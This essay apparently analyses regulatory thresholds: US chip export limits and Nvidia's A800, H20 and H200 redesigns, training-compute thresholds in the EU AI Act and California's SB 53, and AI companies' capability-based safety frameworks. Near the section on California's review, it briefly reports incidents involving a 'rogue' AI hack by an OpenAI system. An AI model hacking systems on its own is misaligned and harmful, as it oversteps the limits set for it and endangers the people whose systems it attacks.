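The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022. It wanted to slow China's military use of AI and supercomputers, and it said it would refuse most licence applications. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence only for chips that both scored at least 4,800 for computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

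The performance score is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4% above the limit. Its data rate was 600 GB/s, exactly at the limit. Officials had told Nvidia in August that they were setting both limits at roughly the level of the A100, according to SiliconANGLE (2022).

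A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by changing whichever feature its customers would miss least. It kept the A100's computing power, cut the data rate to 400 GB/s and called the result the A800. Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Chinese server makers were already advertising it by early November. Nvidia later made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800.

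The rule also covered chips that buyers could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s, so a software setting would not have been enough. Nvidia told Lee that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. It also openly described the chip as an alternative to the A100 for customers in China, so no statistical test for bunching is needed to show what it did.

### What a slower connection costs

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. Each chip does part of the calculation and regularly exchanges results with the others, so a slower connection can leave chips idle.

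Accounts differ on how much the lower rate mattered in practice. Wayne Lam, an industry analyst whom Lee interviewed, called it a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Wafer Wars* that the A800 and H800 performed almost identically to the originals in real AI applications, and that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. Neither gave measurements to support their judgement, and both could be right about different kinds of work.

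If each step of a training run takes 100 milliseconds of calculation and then 10 milliseconds of data exchange at 600 GB/s, cutting the rate to 400 GB/s lengthens the exchange to 15 milliseconds and the whole step from 110 to 115, or about 5%. If the exchange took 50 milliseconds at the full rate, it would take 75 at the lower one, and the step would be 17% longer. Even a job that only exchanged data would take just 50% longer. Engineers can reduce the delay by having chips exchange one set of results while they calculate the next.

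The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H800's slower chip-to-chip connection may well have made training take more time and engineering effort, but V3 still competed with leading American models when it came out in December 2024.

### Performance for each square millimetre

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips below its limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the data-rate test. (In one reply to a public comment in the same document, the Bureau says it kept the test, but the new criteria don't include it.) The A800 had the same computing score as the A100, so it now needed a licence too.

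The Bureau defined the computing score more carefully and renamed it total processing performance. It added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's computing silicon in square millimetres. The A100 has a total processing performance of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 6.04.

A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. A designer could no longer avoid the requirement by making a chip that met only one of these two conditions.

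The Bureau added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a company divided the A100's design into two chips of 413 square millimetres, each scoring 2,496. Each would be far below 4,800, but together they would match the A100's computing power. Halving the chip halves both its area and its score, so the density would still be 6.04 and each half would need a licence. Dividing the design into three would not avoid the licence requirement either, because each part would score 1,664.

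Four parts would score 1,248 each, below the 1,600 minimum, so they would escape the density test. A buyer would have to connect four times as many chips to get the same computing power. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the company couldn't mount the four on one circuit board, because the Bureau counts chips on the same board together. Like the rule for cash deposits, this aggregation rule has a limit, since it doesn't combine chips on separate boards.

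CSET also notes that the Bureau doesn't count separate memory stacks as part of a chip's area. If it did, a designer could lower the chip's performance density just by attaching more memory, which would also make the chip more useful.

A lower tier covered chips that narrowly missed the main limits. An exporter had to notify the Bureau 25 days before sending one to China, and the government could object. This tier applied to data-centre chips that scored from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and to chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023) calculates both measures for several well-known chips.

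| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Requirement for China from October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Full licence |
| Google TPUv4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | Full licence, because of density |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | Advance notice |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | None |

The Bureau treated gaming chips more leniently. If a chip was not designed or marketed for data centres, the exporter only had to notify the Bureau in advance, and only if the chip scored 4,800 or more.

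Many observers thought the new rule would end the redesigns. Goujon and Kleinhans read it as a signal that chip companies should not bother making high-performance products for China, because the rules would eventually cover those products too. A week after the announcement, Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had "no way to really game these rules".

### The H20

Patel, Nishball and Xie changed their minds about two weeks later. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023), they reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China and would begin mass production within a month. The most powerful was the H20.

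Nvidia based the H20 on the same piece of silicon as the H100, with an area of about 814 square millimetres, but disabled much of its computing capacity. According to its published specifications, the H20 can do 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of 148 × 16 = 2,368 and a performance density of 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91. The disabled parts still count towards the area, which helps keep the density low.

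Those figures put the H20 below the new lower tier as well as the main limits. At 150 trillion operations a second it would have scored 2,400, and Nvidia would have had to notify the Bureau before exporting it. As with the Colombian purchases, the move from just under one limit to just under the next is good evidence that the limits were shaping Nvidia's designs.

The Bureau's two measures, like the data-rate test of 2022, left out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its attached memory. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100.

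Memory bandwidth matters most during inference, when a model is answering. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's stored parameters. Suppose a model has 70 billion 8-bit parameters, which take up 70 gigabytes, and needs two operations per parameter for each token. The chips' published peak speeds give these times for producing the next token.

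| Task | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the parameters once | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms |
| Calculate one token for 1 user | 0.5 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Calculate one token for each of 100 users | 47 ms | 7 ms |

A chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower task determines the total time. With one user, both chips spend nearly all their time reading, and the H20 is about 19% faster. Patel, Nishball and Xie gave a similar advantage for inference, more than 20%. With 100 users, each chip still reads the parameters once but does 100 times as much calculation, so the H20 needs 47 milliseconds and the H100 needs 21. Real systems are more complicated, partly because each user's conversation also takes up memory, but the example shows why the H20 could be better or much worse than the H100, depending on how a buyer used it.

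Training depends more on computing speed than inference does. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the peak computing speed of one H100, and would also have to pay for the extra electricity, space and connections. The 2023 limits therefore made it more expensive for Chinese developers to train large models, the use that most worried the Bureau. The limits restricted inference much less, and this gap has become more important as developers use more compute for inference.

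### Meeting the test or defeating its purpose

Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control", and there is a good case for this view. The Bureau had chosen exact figures, and it later said it had calibrated its approach to avoid unduly interfering with commercial trade, so some chips were bound to remain legal. A company can hardly plan a product that takes years to develop if meeting the published limits is not enough. Unlike the American ban on structuring, the rule also applied regardless of the designer's purpose.

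The Bureau answered that it had set the limits to restrict the training of powerful AI models, and that chips below the limits could train them nearly as well as the restricted chips. On this view, Nvidia had followed the wording of the rule, but its chips still posed most of the danger the rule was meant to reduce.

The Bureau has the better argument about the A800. Nvidia cut the data rate by a third but kept all the computing power, so most of what the rule was meant to catch remained. The H20 is harder to classify. Its computing speed is about 85% lower than the H100's, a large reduction in the ability the Bureau said it cared about, but Nvidia improved its memory bandwidth, which the Bureau's limits ignored. The H20 therefore looks more like compliance that reduced the harm when used for training, and more like gaming when used for inference.

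### From published limits to individual licences

CSET reported in 2023 that the Biden administration expected to update the rules every year. Nvidia could sell its redesigned chips between revisions, and the A800 was on sale for about a year before the Bureau restricted it. Even then, Nvidia told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong (Hetzner, 2023, *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*).

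The H20 lasted somewhat longer, until April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its data rate to other chips, or a combination of the two. Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a stock-market filing. The rules had caught up, as Goujon and Kleinhans predicted, and this time the redesign led to a large loss for Nvidia, which later recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

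The government soon relaxed its position. In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences for the H20, and in August President Donald Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue. On 8 December he announced that he would also allow sales of the H200 in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The H200 has the same computing score as the H100, which is more than six times the H20's. Its memory is faster than that of either chip.

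The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January. Exporters still need a licence, but the Bureau now considers each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. It still presumes that it will refuse applications for more powerful chips. The Bureau's published limits now include memory bandwidth, but the performance limit is more than four times the 4,800 set in 2022. The new limits closely fit existing products, as happened with the A100 in 2022. AMD's MI325X, which the Bureau names as an example, scores about 20,900.

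Several details make another redesign harder. The Bureau counts any connection between a chip and its memory as memory bandwidth unless the exporter has already counted it in the data rate to other chips, so a designer can't keep a connection out of both measures. The exporter must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

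The sales conditions may matter even more. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. For each product, the exporter must also show that the total computing performance of the chips it sends to China is no more than half that of the chips it has shipped to American customers. A chip designed only for China, like the A800 or the H20, would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero.

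Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in a Bureau press release. He said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. That argument doesn't answer the Bureau's earlier finding that much weaker chips were dangerous enough to restrict.

When officials decide each application, a chip company gains less from slightly lowering a chip's score and more from persuading the officials. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the January rule followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The Information reported that Kessler pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's summary in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

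Approval to export AI chips to China has not always led to delivery. Records released by a House committee show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that H200 deliveries were still negligible in July, with both Washington and Beijing scrutinising the trade.

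Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, without giving a reason. A few days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government didn't need to restrict older Nvidia chips any further, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). So at the start of December these sales had stopped, even though the government was willing to license the chips.

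## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

AI laws in the European Union and several American states set thresholds by training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas American export controls measure how much a single chip can do in a second. The EU's threshold for extra duties is 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California's is 10²⁶, ten times as many. Legislators first chose these figures when a bigger training run was the main way to get a better model. That is less true now, and one leading developer says most of its 2026 models fell below California's threshold.

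### What each threshold triggers

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over five weeks and 10²⁶ in about a year. Real training runs need more time or more chips because chips rarely work at full speed throughout.

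| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report by the time a new or substantially modified frontier model is deployed |
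| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally |

The EU Act only presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, calls any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations a frontier model. According to the bill text, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that breaks the law.

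New York and Illinois have followed California. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law also uses the 10²⁶ figure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the other two laws.

The 10²⁶ figure first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Developers above it had to tell the federal government about their training runs, security measures and safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order had little time to affect developers, because no known model had crossed 10²⁶ by the end of 2024, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). About 20 models appeared to have crossed 10²⁵ by then.

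SB 53 became narrower on its way through the legislature. According to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025, the bill's supporters made several changes to address opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped models that did not meet the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. In its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

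### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They base this on scaling laws, the finding that models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting text. Fewer errors tend to go with greater ability. A developer also knows the compute figure early, and a company that rents out chips can check it afterwards without learning how the model works. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares most small developers.

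They also think the measure is fairly hard to game, because a developer that uses less compute with the same design and training method will normally get a less capable, and therefore less dangerous, model. If that holds, staying below the threshold looks more like a factory cutting its output than like Nvidia slowing the A800's connection while keeping the chip's full computing power.

Heim and Koessler would use the compute threshold to trigger notification and testing, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. The test results would help determine those. Regulators could require some precautions at once, provided that developers could drop them if they turned out to be unnecessary. If a harmless model crossed the threshold, its developer would face only the cost of the tests and perhaps some temporary precautions. But a dangerous model below the threshold may never get tested.

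The right threshold also changes over time, and it can rise or fall. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. It may need to rise because cheaper computing lets smaller companies reach it, or because experience may show that models just above it are harmless. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that pace, a developer moves from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about 20 months.

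### How the link has weakened

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI and policy specialists from Google DeepMind argued that training compute had become a steadily worse guide to what a model can do. When the EU drafted its Act, 90 to 99% of training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Since then, developers have found ways to gain more ability per operation in later stages.

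The clearest example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of advanced science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1, at a high setting, scored 77% and 95% on the same tests. Epoch AI thinks o1's extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. These are estimates, because OpenAI hasn't published the figures or confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting o1 use more compute for each answer.

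This undercuts some of Heim and Koessler's advice. They recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute. Epoch AI found that by 2025 the compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Growth that fast can't continue once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's budget, but by then a count of pre-training alone would leave out much of the compute used.

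Distillation causes a different problem. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student learns much more per operation than it would alone. An early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability for 3% of the compute. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a student with 0.3 × 10²⁶, and sells only the student. The teacher makes the company a frontier developer under California's SB 53. But the law's definition of a frontier model adds together successive rounds of training on a model and doesn't mention a teacher's compute, so the student apparently doesn't qualify. The company would then not have to publish a transparency report for the model its customers use.

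Developers and users can also make a model more capable after training by using more compute for inference, which the compute laws don't count. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, within limits, using 100 to 1,000 times more compute for inference can make up for using about 100 times less in training. On that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could sometimes match one trained with 10²⁶. Few companies would want to pay for that much inference on every customer's question, but it might be worth it for one valuable problem. Tools such as web search and coding software also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute.

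Epoch AI still sees a role for compute thresholds, partly because the most capable models will probably keep coming from companies that spend heavily on compute. Like Heim and Koessler, it wants to use compute to pick out models to examine. They disagree mainly about how much this filter now misses. Epoch AI suggests that governments could also regulate whole organisations, so that they would not have to define every kind of compute. California already does this to a small extent by tying the heavier duties to revenue.

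### Which operations count

Legislators can close some gaps by deciding what to add together. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and later uses another 0.3 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. Neither run reaches California's threshold alone. Together they do:

0.8 × 10²⁶ + 0.3 × 10²⁶ = 1.1 × 10²⁶

SB 53 requires a developer to add together the compute used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the definition of a frontier model reproduced by the California Department of Technology. The rule for cash deposits also adds amounts together, but only within one day. SB 53 has no such time limit, so a developer gains nothing by waiting a year between runs. The law also applies as soon as a developer starts a run that it intends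 to take past 10²⁶ operations, so the developer can't put off its duties because the run is unfinished.

The EU's total is wider in one respect. A recital in the Act, which guides how officials and courts read it, counts all compute meant to improve a model before deployment, including compute used to generate synthetic data (training text that other models produce). According to Epoch AI, generating such data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, which Epoch calls an extreme case. A developer that used 0.85 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 0.2 × 10²⁵ to generate the data would cross the European threshold only because the Act counts both.

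The threshold is harder to apply when two companies train the same model. Suppose that one company does the pre-training in the earlier example and an unrelated company does the reinforcement learning. The model still receives 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations of training, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, and neither company has. California's law would apparently cover neither of them. The law does add together the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large group can't escape the heavier duties by training its models in a subsidiary with little income. But the compute definition doesn't mention affiliates, so a court might have to decide whether two subsidiaries that train the same model count as one person.

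Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. In the example, the second company used 37.5% of the original's compute (0.3 ÷ 0.8), so it would take on a provider's duties. If it had used 0.2 × 10²⁶, or 25%, it generally would not.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, set a fixed figure instead. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model. The second company in the example used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but the rule would not have applied because the original model had not exceeded 10²⁶. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

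Biden's order didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed another rule, which would have counted fine-tuning only if it used more than 15% of the original training compute. They chose that level because fine-tuning improved a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. The rule would spare the many developers who make small adjustments to a model from having to measure them.

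However, a cutoff at 15% creates a new notch. A developer could use 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations for pre-training and 0.13 × 10²⁶ for fine-tuning, which is just over 14% of the pre-training amount. The total would be 1.03 × 10²⁶, but only the 0.9 × 10²⁶ would count. The evidence for 15% is also weak. Pistillo and Villalobos chart three families of models for which fine-tuning took less than 10% of training compute, and describe its effect on some narrow tasks as significant. California's rule of counting everything has neither problem, although developers have to keep more records.

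Their remaining proposals would add the compute that a training method saves to the model's total. Model expansion, for example, means enlarging a trained model and training it further instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at between 20% and 76%. A model that took 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations would count as 0.63 × 10²⁶ at the low end of that range and 2.08 × 10²⁶ at the high end. Whether the model crossed the threshold would depend on which estimate the regulator chose, and Pistillo and Villalobos say the underlying experiments weren't designed to measure these savings.

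### Powers to look past the number

The EU has a more general remedy. The Commission can decide that a model with training compute below 10²⁵ poses systemic risk if it has what the Act calls high-impact capabilities, so staying below the number isn't a complete defence. Unlike a prosecutor in a structuring case, the Commission doesn't have to show that the provider was trying to avoid the threshold. It can also change the 10²⁵ figure through secondary legislation as algorithms and chips improve.

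California removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition, which was the closest thing it had to this. An early draft of SB 1047 had gone further, covering any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. A distilled model or one with heavy reasoning training might well have met that test.

As with suspicious activity reports, the drawback of such powers is that developers can't be sure in advance whether they are covered. Officials can judge a finished model with less guesswork, but by then it may already be on sale.

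### Anthropic's disclosure and the 10²⁵ proposal

In late 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers.

McCandlish's account suggests that a company at the frontier can release strong models without crossing the threshold at all. Most observers had worried about the opposite. When SB 53 was new, the law firm Orrick expected in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more models could cross 10²⁶ over time and bring more developers under the law.

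The disclosure is less significant than it sounds, for two reasons. Anthropic sells Claude in several sizes, so "most" models could include many small ones and leave out the most capable. And a developer that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ is still a frontier developer, with the duties that apply to the whole company. It avoids only the transparency report for each model below the threshold, though that still matters if those models are capable enough to be dangerous.

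David Sacks, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, objected on 30 November to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said this is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. The threshold could therefore impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers, which large laboratories could absorb more easily. Kaplow describes the same economies-of-scale argument for exempting small firms. It has some merit, because about 20 models had already crossed 10²⁵ by the end of 2024, and many models above it today are probably far from the frontier.

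But the objection applies much more to a threshold that covers all developers than to one that covers only large ones. If "large" meant something like California's $500 million in revenue, the independent developers Sacks has in mind would be exempt. A fast-growing company could still face a jump in duties when its revenue passed that figure, though by then it would be better able to pay for them. The remaining weakness, which California's legislature admitted, is that a small company can also build a dangerous model.

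Sacks and McCandlish may both be right about the figures. If some leading models take about 10²⁷ operations to train and many Claude models take less than 10²⁶, the training compute of frontier companies' models differs by more than a factor of ten. A threshold just below the largest runs would miss many capable models, while one low enough to include them would also catch many weaker ones. Adding a revenue condition excludes some of the weaker models, but it does so based on the company's revenue rather than the model itself.

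### Gaming or efficiency

There appears to be no published case of a developer cutting or dividing a training run to stay below a legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could do this, but give no example of one that did it for that reason. They quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argued in 2024 that the European threshold encourages providers to optimise models to fall under it without making them less dangerous. Her prediction about incentives is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that any developer has responded to them.

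The methods that lower training compute have ordinary commercial uses. Epoch AI explains that companies distil models because small ones are faster and cheaper to run. They invest in reasoning training because it improves a model more than the same amount of pre-training would. Developers would do both even without SB 53. McCandlish's disclosure is consistent with this explanation, since a company trying to keep its models below 10²⁶ would have little reason to publicise this and propose a lower threshold.

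Developers also have little reason to avoid California's current duties. SB 1047 would have covered training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, and a transparency report costs little compared with such a run. French employers with close to 50 staff had more to gain, relative to their size, from avoiding a works council. Developers would have a stronger incentive to stay below the threshold if legislators also used it to trigger outside audits or a government power to shut models down.

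A bunching test would need much better data than researchers have. To see whether unusually many models fall just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, they would need the training compute of every substantial model, counted in the same way. Most published figures are outsiders' estimates. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations might be listed anywhere from 0.45 × 10²⁶ to 1.8 × 10²⁶, and such errors would hide a real cluster below the threshold.

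Figures from the developers would be more precise, but the French tax returns show why researchers should check such figures against a second record, such as the logs of the companies that supply the chips. There may also be too few models near either threshold for a reliable curve, whereas the French studies had thousands of firms at each size. A developer's planning documents could be more revealing than a graph if they showed, for example, that the company planned a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and cut it to 0.95 × 10²⁶ after its lawyers read SB 53.

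The 10²⁶ threshold applied from October 2023, disappeared when Trump revoked the order, and returned when SB 53 took effect. These changes provide only a weak natural experiment on whether developers hold training runs below it. No known model had reached 10²⁶ by the end of 2024, so developers had hardly any large runs to hold back during the first period. Comparing models covered by the European and Californian thresholds would also be difficult, because many developers sell the same model in both places.

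### California's review of its definitions

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The Department collected public comments until June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. California's register of reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the deadline but no completed report. The Department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold.

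The Department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of companies, academics and others. It must also favour definitions that are simple, that let a developer know before training whether they will apply, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria favour compute over a direct test of ability. They may also support a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the EU already uses. None of the criteria specifically covers how easily a developer could keep a dangerous model below the threshold, though the Department could consider this when it decides whether the definitions still describe the frontier.

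Earlier expert advice to the state pointed towards a broader approach. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that a fixed threshold can miss risky small models and catch harmless large ones. On that view, a small model that helps people write malware deserves more scrutiny than a large one that only analyses business data.

A separate state review, commissioned in September by the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), has already produced recommendations. The order followed incidents that included a hack by OpenAI's AI. SB 53 did not cover that hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The order asked for advice on outside auditors, verified safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models and the definition of a reportable incident, but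 did not specifically ask about the compute threshold.

The state's Government Operations Agency completed the review in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. The main recommendations do not include a new compute figure. But if the baseline standards applied to every AI company, a developer could not avoid them by keeping its models below 10²⁶. The threshold would then matter only for any further duties the legislature attached to it.

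## Capability thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also set thresholds based on what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The developer writes the threshold, tests its own models against it and can later change the wording. By contrast, French employers reported their own headcounts against a threshold of 50 that parliament chose, and Nvidia designed its own chips under limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security set.

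### How the frameworks work

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached them.

The three companies watch for much the same dangers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ones as cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, a company describes an ability, tests its models for it and promises certain safeguards once a model has it.

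OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* has two capability levels. OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. Anthropic originally grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, was meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

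A model's ability is a closer proxy for harm than its training compute, though Raman and colleagues still call it imperfect. Ability is also much harder to measure. Anyone with the right records can count operations or employees, but a test only shows how a model did on particular tasks, and someone then has to decide whether the scores show that the model has the ability the company described.

### ASL-3 without a confirmed crossing

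Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, although it had not determined whether the model needed those protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required the higher standard both when a model reached the threshold and when the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The policy also let the company apply a higher standard without being sure a model needed it.

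Anthropic's rule reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring safeguards even when it was unclear whether a model had crossed the threshold. The company therefore could not avoid them just by leaving the question open, but it could still have avoided them by running weak tests and treating the low scores as proof of safety.

For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related information. It also added more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow a thief because the weights are so large. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company started this work before any model required it, and that it might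 remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. From 14 May it did not require protection against any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the safeguards than from theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable for weapons, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

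### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under this policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a list of what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

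Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported still gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Evidence this uncertain was unlikely to persuade governments or competitors to act, and American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from regulation.

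The later safety levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security against model theft by the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and expected it to require help from the national security community.

Competition was the most important reason. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

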